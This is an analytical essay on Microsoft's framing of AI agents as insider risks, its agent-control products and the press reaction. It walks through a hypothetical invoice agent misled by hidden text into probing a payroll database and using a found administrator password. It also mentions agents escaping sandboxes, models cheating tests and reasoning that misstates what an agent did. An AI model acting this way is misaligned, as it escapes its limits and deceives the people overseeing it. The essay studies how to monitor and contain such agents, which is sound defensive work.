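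Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, points out that Microsoft profits from selling the means of supervision. He also thinks the warning carries weight, because companies rarely disparage products they have invested billions in. Neither point shows whether the argument is sound. Neely suggests that executives ask who can stop an agent that handles sensitive data, and whether that person answers to them or to the supplier. A company that uses Copilot has to ask Microsoft these questions.

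## Keeping authority outside the model

If nobody can fully inspect a model, the company that deploys it needs limits that work without full inspection. Nadella proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The provider supplies the model, while the company decides what the model can access and do, and enforces those decisions with controls the model can't change.

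Suppose the finance department doesn't want the invoice agent to pay more than £5,000 without approval. It could write that rule into the agent's instructions. The model would probably comply, but it might lose track of the rule during a long task, or a fraudster's hidden text might trick it into applying a higher limit. The department could instead set the limit in the payment system, which would then reject a £50,000 request whatever reason the model gave.

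Nadella wants engineers to separate the model from its harness and its "action space", the set of things it can do. In the invoice example, the model writes a request to pay a supplier, the harness passes the request on, and a separate service checks it against the limits before any money moves. A company with this arrangement could also switch to another provider's model and keep the same limits.

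### A principle from the 1970s

Nadella builds on a security principle, which he dates to the 1970s, that a program must not be able to "bypass or tamper ..." whatever enforces its permissions. He doesn't name a source, but the principle likely comes from the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to reach files they weren't cleared to see.

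Anderson's answer was the "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource against what the program's user is allowed to do. He required that programs be unable to tamper with the checking mechanism, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Nadella's "tamper" and "bypass" correspond to the first two requirements, but his essay has no equivalent of the third.

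Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out design principles for secure systems, including least privilege and "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object. Nadella's advice to limit privileges recalls least privilege, but his sentence is closer to Anderson's requirements.

The old idea suits AI models because a reference monitor never had to understand the programs it restricted. It could block a program's access to a file regardless of why the program requested it. For the same reason, it can't assess whether a permitted action is a good one. It can check that the invoice agent is allowed to pay a certain supplier £4,000, but someone or something else has to judge whether the company owes the money.

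### The seven principles

Nadella lists seven principles for building such systems. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

| Principle | In plain words | What it would require for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on a single model, and no model checks its own work | A different model, or an ordinary program, compares each payment with the order |
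| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and nobody can alter | The payment system keeps its own log, which the agent can't edit |
| Verifiability | The company keeps testing the whole system, including failures and attacks | After every model update, staff feed the agent duplicate invoices and invoices with hidden instructions |
| Independent controls | The company itself decides what the model can access and do | The finance department can lower the payment limit without asking the provider |
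| Independent auditability | The checks, and the evidence they use, don't depend on the model under review | The auditor works from the bank's records and not from the agent's summary |
| Containment | The company assumes from the start that the model is compromised, and can always stop it | The agent reaches only the systems it needs, and a named person can halt it in the middle of a batch |
| Incident disclosure | Those affected find out promptly, and the industry learns what failed | The company tells a supplier whose payment went astray, and the provider warns other customers if its model was at fault |

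Nadella calls these "principles of observability", but independent controls and containment are more about limiting what an agent can do than observing it. Those limits matter because even a perfect log of a fraudulent payment doesn't recover the money.

Containment is the hardest to apply literally, because no sensible company would let an agent pay its bills if it believed the agent was compromised. A more workable approach is to ask what an attacker in full control of the agent could do with each permission, and set limits that keep the loss bearable. If the agent can pay at most £5,000 at a time and £20,000 a day, and staff check the payments against the bank statement every evening, an attacker could take about £20,000 before anyone noticed. This estimate requires no knowledge of the model, but it depends on the limits holding and the evening check catching the theft.

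Incident disclosure depends on the agent's provider as well as the company using it. Nadella wants disclosures to include "implementation details that change the behavior of agents at runtime", which could cover a provider's changes to a hosted agent's harness or standing instructions. If such a change leads to invoice errors, the finance department may never find out why unless the provider tells it.

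### The controls Microsoft announced in October

Microsoft's products follow the same general plan, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, describes as surrounding "non-deterministic intelligence with deterministic controls". A deterministic control always gives the same answer to the same request under the same conditions, while a model may not.

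The first step is to find the agents. Microsoft's tools recognise 60 types of local agent on employees' machines, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot. A company can add the agents it finds to a registry that tracks each one's owner, activity and risk.

Each agent then gets an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. Pogorelec notes that this identity is separate from that of the person who uses or sponsors the agent. If a developer's coding agent starts deleting files, the company can restrict the agent while the developer keeps working.

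A feature called Dynamic Permissions controls what the agent can do with its identity. The agent starts with little or no authority and receives what an approved task requires for as long as the task lasts. Riley reports that companywide limits also stop it from holding more authority than the person it works for. In a July post on least privilege, Microsoft (2026) had explained that permissions need to be tighter because agents chain actions across several systems while "no single human explicitly approves each step". An agent that keeps all its permissions between tasks could combine them in a way that nobody reviewed.

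The agent can run inside a Microsoft Execution Container, a type of sandbox. The monitoring software sits outside the container, so a compromised agent can't switch it off, according to Riley. That is true as long as the agent stays inside the container. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July, so a company should also protect the monitoring software from escaped agents.

While the agent works, a feature called Dynamic Agent Risk keeps updating its risk score. The score draws on signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools, and rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Dynamic Conditional Access then reduces the agent's access as the score rises. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists some possible responses. The software can remove the agent's ability to change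 anything, narrow the data and network connections it can use, end temporary access early, or make it wait for a person's approval. At the top of the scale, the software can isolate or stop the agent.

A change in the score prompts the Guardian Agents in Project Perception to investigate. They can recommend containment or apply it on their own. Staff use "playbooks" to set the security outcome they want, and people keep control of policy and approval rules.

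### One agent, from normal work to shutdown

Suppose the finance department gives the invoice agent 40 invoices. For this batch, the agent may read the invoice mailbox and the purchasing records and enter payments, and these permissions end when the batch is finished. The agent pays the first 25 invoices normally.

The next invoice contains hidden text telling the agent that the supplier's new bank details are in the payroll database. The agent tries to open the database and fails, because payroll isn't part of its task. It tries twice more by other routes. Its risk score rises, and it loses the ability to change anything. It can still read invoices and prepare payments, but it can't enter the payments.

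One of the prepared payments is to a supplier that will stop deliveries at noon. The system holds this payment for the accounts manager, who has to verify her identity before she can approve it. She checks the bank details by phone and approves the payment.

The agent then finds an administrator's password in an old email and tries to use it. The attempt raises the score to its maximum, and the software shuts the agent down. The Guardian Agents, which began investigating when the score first rose, have traced the agent's behavior to the hidden text. The security team removes that invoice, changes the administrator's password and starts a new agent on the rest of the batch.

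This sequence works because the agent did something conspicuous before it did any damage. Suppose the hidden text had only supplied a new account number for a familiar supplier. The agent could have paid the fraudster £4,000 within its permissions, and its score might never have risen. Controls that respond to a rising score can't prevent a first harmful action that looks normal. The company therefore needs to require approval for changes to bank details, whatever the score is.

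### What customers could use

In October, customers couldn't yet buy most of this as a finished product. Microsoft's posts gave no release dates for the new risk controls. Digital Matters cites a GeekWire report that they were in private preview, open only to selected customers, and that Microsoft planned to make them more widely available at the Ignite conference. At Ignite, on 17 November, Microsoft moved several of them forward.

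| Control | October 2026 | From Ignite in November |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of local agents | 60 types, live on Windows and in preview on macOS | Growing to 65 types |
| Entra identities for agents | Microsoft was extending them to more kinds of local agent | In preview for agents on other companies' platforms |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Private preview | Preview |
| Dynamic Permissions | Private preview | Preview |
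| Dynamic Conditional Access | Private preview | Templates for agents' access policies in preview |
| Guardian Agents | Announced without a date | Not among the five agents that became generally available |

The wider identity scheme could matter a great deal to companies that build agents on several platforms. Microsoft (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that the scheme would cover agents on platforms from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and that the rollout was due to finish in December. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. In *AI is changing access*, Microsoft (2026) extended its existing system of temporary administrator rights to AI agents, also in preview. The discovery figure of 65 comes from ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading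 article. According to the summary, companies can also restrict unapproved agents and run approved ones in execution containers.

At Ignite, Project Perception was renamed Microsoft Perception and part of it became generally available. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the release covered four blue agents and the Recon Agent, while other features stayed in preview. A customer who wants Guardian Agents to supervise its invoice agent therefore shouldn't assume that the release included them.

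The price also limits who can use the controls. According to Digital Matters, they require either Microsoft 365 E7, at $99 per user per month, or the Agent 365 add-on combined with a particular Defender plan. E7 would cost a company with 200 users $19,800 a month. Microsoft's cheaper business plans include the basic registry of agents, so a small company can at least begin with an inventory.

Daniel Bradley, a technical architect who holds Microsoft's MVP award for outside experts, tried Dynamic Permissions on the day Ignite opened. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes a page where a company can list pairs of roles that no identity may hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. This lets software enforce the old principle of dividing a sensitive job. It would stop the finance department from accidentally giving both roles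 to one agent, but it wouldn't stop two agents with one role each from working together.

He was less impressed by how much the preview covered. It didn't support many types of resource, and some applications returned the message "Unable to check". He predicted "a complete lack of uptake" in its current form. This was one expert's first look at a new preview in a developer account, and the coverage may improve quickly. The gaps matter because Anderson required the mechanism to run on every access. If the accounting system is one of the applications the software can't check, the invoice agent could hold excessive permissions there without the company finding out.

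Bradley looked at the settings but did not measure whether the controls stop a misbehaving agent. An independent test would mix misbehaving agents with many well-behaved ones and report how many misbehaving agents the controls caught, how many well-behaved agents they interrupted, and how much damage the misbehaving agents did before the controls reduced their access. For now, the case for the controls rests mainly on their design and on Microsoft's descriptions of them.

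### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Nadella recommends using models to test and verify each other, but he warns that this can create "nested black boxes". If a company can't see inside a model or the harness around it, a second model set to watch them adds one more thing it can't see inside. The warning also applies to Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that watch other AI agents.

Many of the October controls don't depend on a model's judgement once someone has set them up. The software can enforce payment limits, expiry times, container boundaries, a ban on holding two roles, and a rule that certain payments always need a person's approval, all without interpreting anything.

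The risk score is different because someone or something has to interpret what the agent was supposed to be doing. An invoice agent that opens an unfamiliar folder may be looking for a missing order or following a fraudster's instructions. Either a statistical program or a language model can misjudge which it is, and the Guardian Agents' investigations involve even more judgement.

Dynamic Conditional Access applies fixed rules to a model's risk score. A rule such as "Remove write access when the score passes 70" does nothing if the score stays at 40 when it should be 90, so the whole arrangement isn't deterministic even though its last step is. The most important limits should therefore apply at every score. A company can check them by assuming that the Guardian Agents and the risk score have both failed, and asking what the invoice agent could still do. The company may be able to tolerate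 the agent paying out £20,000 in a day, but if the agent could empty the account, the company is relying on a model's judgement to protect its money.

A Guardian Agent is also an insider, and probably a more powerful one than the agents it watches. It needs access to their records to investigate them and the authority to restrict them. The hidden text in a fraudster's invoice could reach it as evidence and might lead it to conclude that the invoice agent did nothing wrong. A Guardian Agent could also mistakenly stop every agent in the finance department on the last day of the month.

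A company could reduce this danger by letting the Guardian Agents tighten restrictions on their own while requiring a person to loosen them. A mistake would then usually cause a delay, which is easier to fix than a theft. Microsoft's approach is fairly close to this, because the Guardian Agents can apply containment but people control the policies and approval rules. Pogorelec writes that the Guardian Agents also use what they learn to strengthen policies, so customers should ask who approves those changes.

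Another part of Perception handles this well. *What's new in Microsoft Entra* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent that looks for weaknesses in how a company's employees sign in and recommends new access policies. An administrator reviews each recommendation. The policy then starts in "report-only mode", in which the software records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. The model's judgement becomes a fixed rule only after a person has reviewed it and had a chance to see what it would block.

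The objection to so much human review is that it's slow. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) compares a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year ago with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Those were outside attacks, but an invoice agent can also do a lot of harm in 85 minutes. This is a strong argument for letting software restrict an agent immediately, but a weaker one for letting software restore the agent's access, which can usually wait for a person.

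Microsoft's design is weakest on Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse and test the mechanism completely. Its controls span identity, data, devices, networks, cloud systems and the software in which agents run, and no customer could examine all of that. A £5,000 limit in the payment system is simple enough for the finance department to test in an afternoon. Large security products can still help spot trouble, but a company should keep its most important limits in mechanisms it can test itself.

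A company that uses Copilot with a Microsoft model, and supervises it with Entra and Perception, has separated the model from its controls but buys both from Microsoft. It can still set its own limits, as Nadella's principle of independent controls requires. Independent auditability is harder to achieve, because much of the evidence about Microsoft's agent would come from other Microsoft software. An auditor could compare that evidence with the bank's record of the payments.

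### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. In a made-up example, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one agent's work on one task, and 10 of those sessions go badly off course. The monitor in this example catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

The monitor will catch 9 of the 10 bad sessions. It will also flag 1% of the 9,990 good ones, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms will be real, or about 1 in 12. In general, if a share *p* of sessions is bad, and the monitor catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

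If a person needs ten minutes to look into each alarm, 109 alarms a day will take about 18 hours. Reviewers will also learn that eleven alarms in twelve are false, and may start approving the agent's requests without reading them. Human approval can become largely ineffective within weeks.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last remaining bad session. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good sessions, there would be about 19 alarms a day, and nearly half would be real. Catching all 10 bad sessions while still flagging 1% of good ones would produce 110 alarms, of which only 10 would be real. But a company that raises the score needed to trigger an alarm, to get fewer false ones, will probably also miss more bad sessions.

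These numbers support Microsoft's idea of reducing an agent's access in stages. If every alarm shut an agent down, the company would interrupt about 100 harmless sessions a day. Switching the flagged agents to read-only access for a few minutes would be much less disruptive, and would still stop the 9 bad ones from changing anything further.

Suppose Guardian Agents, acting as a second model, investigate all 109 alarms, correctly dismiss 95% of the false ones and keep 95% of the real ones. People would then have about 14 alarms to review, of which 8 or 9 would be real. That would be a large improvement, but it assumes that whatever misled the first monitor doesn't also mislead the Guardian Agents. They also can't catch the tenth bad session if they investigate only sessions the monitor flagged, and that session could be the most dangerous of the day if its agent was deliberately hiding what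 it did.

Microsoft already uses agents for similar work on ordinary security alerts. It reports that Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, reaching a verdict on each and explaining its reasoning. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, so a customer would also need to know how often the agent's verdicts are wrong to calculate how many real attacks it dismisses.

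### Reading the model's reasoning

One reason Nadella insists on access to the model's chain of thought is that it can help a person investigating an alarm understand why the agent acted as it did. If the log shows that the invoice agent tried to open the payroll database at 10:14, its written reasoning might show whether it was looking for a supplier's phone number or obeying hidden text. That would help the investigator decide whether to give the agent clearer instructions or search every other invoice from that sender for hidden text.

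He concedes, though, that the reasoning may not reflect what led the model to its answer. The agent might approve an invoice because its layout resembles others that went through, then write that it had compared the invoice with the order. The log can expose this false account by showing that the agent never opened the purchasing records. It is less help if the agent opened the records but ignored them.

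This makes a chain of thought more useful as evidence against an agent than as evidence for it. A company has good reason to stop an agent that writes that it will skip a check to save time, but it learns much less when the agent writes nothing suspicious, because the model may have left out what mattered. The reasoning could also become less useful if providers trained models to write reasoning that monitors approve of, since a model could learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour.

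Riley reports that Gallot called for future controls to explain why an agent acts, which would go beyond what Microsoft announced in October. Such an explanation would have to draw on more than the agent's own account, or it would be no more reliable than the chain of thought. If a Guardian Agent wrote the explanation, the company would have one model's interpretation of another, which is close to the nested black boxes Nadella warned about.

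Nadella's principle about observing everything sets a more achievable goal, which is to reproduce how an outcome came about "without relying on the model to attest to it". For a wrong payment, that means keeping the invoice, the model version, the permissions in force and a record of every action the agent took. Agent 365 can supply part of this. Microsoft says that, on supported platforms, it shows what somebody asked an agent to do, what the agent did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. With that record, the finance department can block the route the payment took, but it would need to know why the agent took that route to judge whether the agent will look for another.

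## How the press and commentators received it

Journalists covered Nadella's essay between 10 and 12 October, when Microsoft had no new product tied to it. From 19 October, they covered Gallot's announcement, which came with a new product. Critics mainly objected that Microsoft profits from the danger it describes. They raised this objection in the first days and made it more sharply once Microsoft had a product to sell.

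### After the essay

Nadella posted the essay on X on the morning of Saturday 10 October. The next day The Business Index wrote that "the world's biggest seller of workplace AI" wanted customers to treat the product like "a potential mole on the payroll". "Mole" implies an intent to do harm, but Nadella had called models insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious". The site's point about money was stronger. It asked who would have to build the emergency brake and guessed that it wouldn't be Microsoft. Eight days later Microsoft announced software that can stop an agent, but customers would have to pay for it, so the guess was half right.

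The Next Web also led with the brake. Constantin put it in the headline on 12 October and quoted Nadella's line that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model "mid-task". The brake belongs to only one of Nadella's seven principles, and it helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Without a payment limit, a finance department might not stop its invoice agent until the money has gone. Constantin also described the other principles, including a company's right to decide for itself what a model can access.

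Constantin dropped the word "necessarily" when paraphrasing Nadella's reason for treating models as insider risks, writing that it was "not because they are malicious". This sounds like an assurance that models mean no harm, but Nadella had left open the possibility that they might.

Constantin reported that the post drew responses from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and from Elon Musk. Neither is neutral, since Suleyman works for Nadella and Musk's company makes the Grok models. In September, Constantin had already reported, in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (2026), Suleyman's argument that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control. "AIs are not conscious," he said. Suleyman was objecting to how a provider shapes its model, which is part of the alignment problem that Nadella set aside. The two positions are compatible, because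 a company that distrusts a provider's training has more reason to want controls outside the model. But Suleyman was also criticising a competitor, since his own division builds frontier models.

### After the launch

Bishop's story for GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, appeared at 6:05 a.m. Pacific time on 19 October, five minutes after Microsoft's post. He had presumably seen the announcement in advance, which is common with product launches. He led with the tools. Riley published at SiliconANGLE nearly ten hours later. He also began with the controls, but he explained Gallot's reasoning and linked to Nadella's essay.

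Several trade publications also covered the tools. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track*, considered what they could mean for IT teams and workers. MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) brought the story to readers in advertising and marketing. A week later, Digital Matters examined what a small nonprofit could use without paying for Microsoft's E7 plan.

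Other writers led with the danger. TechCrunch used Gallot's remark about trust in its headline on the day of the launch. The next day, the Indian newspaper Daily Pioneer published *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026).

| Writer or outlet | Date | What the headline led with | How it described Microsoft's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 19 October | Tools | "unveils" |
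| TechCrunch | 19 October | Distrust | "says" |
| Riley | 19 October | Controls | "targets" |
| Fadilpašić | 20 October | Distrust, then tools | "admits" |
| MediaPost | 20 October | Controls | "builds" |
| Firoz | 20 October | Risk | "warns" |
| Neely | 20 October | Distrust | "warns" |
| Windows Central | 22 October | Distrust | "warns" |

"Admits" is the least accurate of these verbs because it implies that Microsoft would rather have kept the problem quiet. Microsoft described the problem on its corporate blog the day it announced the remedy. It had already told companies in November 2025 not to trust their agents blindly, and Nadella had published his essay nine days before the launch. "Warns" is fairer, because Gallot was addressing customers who might be harmed.

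The TechCrunch and TechRadar headlines also left out "regardless of their origin", so someone who read only the headline could easily think the remark was about other companies' products.

Cale Hunt, in Windows Central, and Neely both wrote that Gallot was not accusing the models of malice. But Hunt also wrote that models can't be trusted because they are "so easily swayed" to achieve results. That suggests someone is influencing them, whereas Gallot's point was that agents can go wrong with nobody interfering. Firoz stayed closer to Gallot's point, writing that agents could compromise a company's data and workflows "without external interference". Riley softened the claim, writing that models cannot be "fully trusted".

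Hunt was more sceptical of Microsoft than the product-led reports were. The company seemed to him to be "racing to make agents more powerful" while building safeguards around them. He expected more incidents like the one at Hugging Face despite the new containment measures. This was a forecast, but journalists had little to test in October, when the main risk controls were still in private preview. A month later, Daniel Bradley's trial of Dynamic Permissions gave customers hands-on evidence that announcements could not provide.

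### An essay that was never private

Neely, an AI governance adviser in Sydney, wrote the most useful criticism of the launch, but he made a factual mistake. He described Nadella's essay as a "private blog" that most people couldn't read, and said the public evidence came from a single report.

Nadella had in fact published the essay on his personal website and on X, where anyone could read it. A member of Free Republic, an American political forum, reposted it there on 11 October, and The Next Web described it in detail the following day. Riley linked to the version on Nadella's site the day before Neely's post. Neely had worked from the TechCrunch article and may have mistaken a personal blog for a private one.

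He discounted Microsoft's warning partly because he thought the public evidence was thin. That reason fails, because a sceptical reader could have checked every quotation against the original. The mistake doesn't affect his point about Microsoft's commercial interest.

### "Microsoft sells the watcher"

Neely criticized Microsoft for supplying AI to businesses, telling them not to trust it, and then charging them for monitoring it. He listed three things that benefit from the fear: the Guardian Agents, agent detection in Microsoft's Defender software, and a hardware kill switch that Microsoft built with the chip company Nvidia. He called the result another "toll booth" for the worried and thought readers should discount such a warning from the company selling the remedy.

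The objection can go further than Neely took it, because a customer would struggle to tell whether the controls had done anything. If an agent does serious harm once in 100,000 tasks and a company gives it 20,000 tasks a month, the company should expect 0.2 incidents a month. The chance of a month with none is then *e*^−0.2, or about 82%, even without any controls. A salesperson could credit the software for the months without incidents and recommend more of it after a month with one. The company could find out whether the controls work only by testing them with agents it had set up to misbehave.

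The argument for watching agents also has no obvious stopping point. If every capable agent needs a watcher, so does the Guardian Agent, and a company that accepts this reasoning without a limit could keep buying layers of monitoring indefinitely.

Other software vendors have the same conflict of interest as Microsoft. CloudEagle, for example, cites research by Okta, which sells identity-management software. In that research, 91% of organisations were already running AI agents, but only 10% had a strategy for governing "non-human identities". Much of the evidence that companies are unprepared for agents comes from firms that want to sell them products for managing agents, so a customer can't avoid the conflict of interest by choosing a different security vendor.

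### What Microsoft owns and depends on

Neely described Microsoft as the company "most deeply invested in OpenAI and Anthropic". That was right about OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The claim is more doubtful for Anthropic, because Amazon had already committed $8 billion to it when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in November 2025. As part of Microsoft's deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Later funding rounds may have changed all these holdings.

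Microsoft both owns part of OpenAI and depends on it. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft AI had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort" while also seeking to extend the OpenAI partnership to 2030, which would keep its early access to OpenAI's best models. He called this a "best-of-both environment" because Microsoft could also pursue its own superintelligence. Windows Central later said in a headline that "around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends on OpenAI. The figure is hard to use without knowing whether it refers to revenue, customers or something else, but nobody disputes that the dependence is large.

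Microsoft therefore invests in both companies, rents them cloud capacity, resells their models, and builds competing ones. With its October products, it also supervises the agents that customers build with those models. A general loss of confidence in frontier models would hurt its investments and cloud sales, but moderate distrust, enough to make customers add controls without giving up their agents, would benefit it.

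### Who gains if models are interchangeable

A second version of the criticism concerns market power. If companies keep authority in a layer outside the model, they can replace the model, and the layer's supplier becomes harder to replace than the model's.

Nadella had been arguing for replaceable models since at least June 2026. He urged companies then to make sure they could replace any "generalist" model, and called this a "key test of your control and sovereignty", according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. The Miami Herald observed that the piece was also a positioning statement, because Microsoft has built its AI strategy around platforms, developer tools and business infrastructure that sit on top of models.

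The commentator unhypedai made the most balanced version of this point in *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*. Nadella wanted companies to build up "token capital", his term for AI systems that absorb the judgement and experience of their staff and improve over time. The commentator thought the idea was serious and necessary, but added that Nadella was also "protecting Microsoft's role as the system of record and control plane". A control plane is the part of a computer system that decides what the other parts may do.

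Earlier software had similar economics. In 2002 the programmer and writer Joel Spolsky observed that smart companies try to turn the products customers buy alongside their own into cheap commodities. When computers became cheap, for instance, buyers had more to spend on the operating system. A company that runs an invoice agent buys both a model and the controls around it. If three models do the job equally well, their makers have to compete on price, and the seller of the controls can try to charge more.

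Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the stake is 27% and a dollar of profit moves from OpenAI to Microsoft's control software, Microsoft loses 27 cents as a shareholder but gains a dollar as a seller, for a net gain of 73 cents. This calculation excludes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for computing power, so the real gain would be smaller if OpenAI's business also shrank.

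But customers have their own reasons to want a choice of models. The Stack noted that Nadella's June piece came days after the US government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its leading models, from customers worldwide. In a Fortune article about another of Nadella's warnings, that AI labs were taking companies' know-how, Nolan (2026) reported that the block had made businesses consider using more than one vendor. A company still has to pay its suppliers if its invoice agent stops working overnight. Nolan also reported that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a cloud company, and that Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, saw customers moving to open models to save money and better understand what they were using. Vogels has an interest too, since Amazon rents out computing power whichever model customers choose,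 but depending on one supplier is risky regardless of his interest.

The criticism is strongest when Nadella's test is applied to the control layer. A company with 40 agents has to retest all of them if it changes its model. If it changes its control layer, and each agent has a dozen permissions, it has to recreate and check 480 permissions, move the logs and give every agent a new identity, which is probably harder. A company that follows Nadella's advice about models but ignores the same problem in its security software will depend on that software instead of on a model.

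### Why a seller would talk down its goods

Neely answered his own objection by pointing out that the warning works against Microsoft's own interests, since the company has billions invested in the systems it is disparaging. Windows Central found the warning notable for much the same reason.

This reply assumes that the warning hurt Microsoft. A statement against the speaker's interest is good evidence because someone who didn't believe it would have no reason to make it. But if fifty customers buy the new controls and ten cancel an AI subscription at the same price, Microsoft profits from the warning. It may have gained even more by reassuring cautious companies that had held back from using agents. Nobody outside Microsoft has the figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the warning hurt the company, and it could well have helped. OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face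 is a clearer example of a company publishing something that hurt it, though OpenAI was under some pressure to explain because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Microsoft's sincerity matters less than this exchange suggests, because outside research supports many of its claims even if Gallot's post is pure marketing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell security controls, found that all five models it tested cheated. Sumer Vaid's experiments on imitation came from Harvard Business School.

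Other claims do rest on Microsoft's word, and for those the discount that Neely recommends is appropriate. Customers have mainly the company's own account of how well its risk score spots a misbehaving agent, or how often the Guardian Agents intervene for no good reason. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check such claims independently, but it doesn't show that they are false.

A seller's motive can also influence what it leaves out, even when everything it says is true. A company that sells control software has little reason to dwell on free remedies, such as setting a payment limit in the accounting system the customer already owns or leaving a particular job to a person. Nadella's essay mostly avoids this problem, since it recommends principles that a company could apply with any tools. Abdo's launch post is more prone to it, since its opening summary directs readers to Microsoft 365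 E7 and Project Perception. By November, Microsoft was using the name of the risk in its sales material, inviting customers at its own conference to "take control of your agentic insiders".

### Whether the rules would bind Microsoft

Nadella's demands for independent controls and audits also apply to Microsoft's own models. How much they require depends on what the controls and audits must be independent of.

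On a narrow reading, the controls only have to be separate from the model, and Microsoft can do that alone by running Copilot on one system and the software that restricts it on another. Neely set a stricter standard, that the organisation that supplies the intelligence "should not be the one deciding what the intelligence may do". He compared this with auditors, who are independent of the firms they audit, and with banks, where the trading desk doesn't keep the only copy of its own risk model. By that standard, a company that uses Copilot with a Microsoft model should get at least some of its checks from outside Microsoft.

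The Enron case supports Neely's comparison with auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud, and in 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies whose accounts they check. Andersen's audit staff were formally separate from its consultants, but that gave investors little protection when the same firm collected both fees. An important difference is that Andersen vouched for Enron to outsiders, whereas a company that buys Microsoft's Guardian Agents is mostly protecting itself and can see some of the results. Still, if a Guardian Agent found a serious fault in Copilot, Microsoft would have to report a defect in one of its own products based on evidence from another.

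Nadella has shown some willingness to accept outside scrutiny. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported that in September he backed the use of AI evaluators during the debate about slowing AI development. If these evaluators examined every maker of frontier models, they would examine Microsoft too. But evaluators who test models for catastrophic dangers wouldn't necessarily examine the software Microsoft sells for supervising agents, which ordinary customers rely on every day.

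Microsoft could settle much of the doubt with a few commitments that customers can check. It could let a customer's own software, or another vendor's, stop a Copilot agent without going through a Microsoft product. It could let customers export an agent's full log in a format that rivals' tools can read. It could also give independent testers access to the Guardian Agents and publish how many misbehaving agents went undetected, including those that run on Microsoft's own models.
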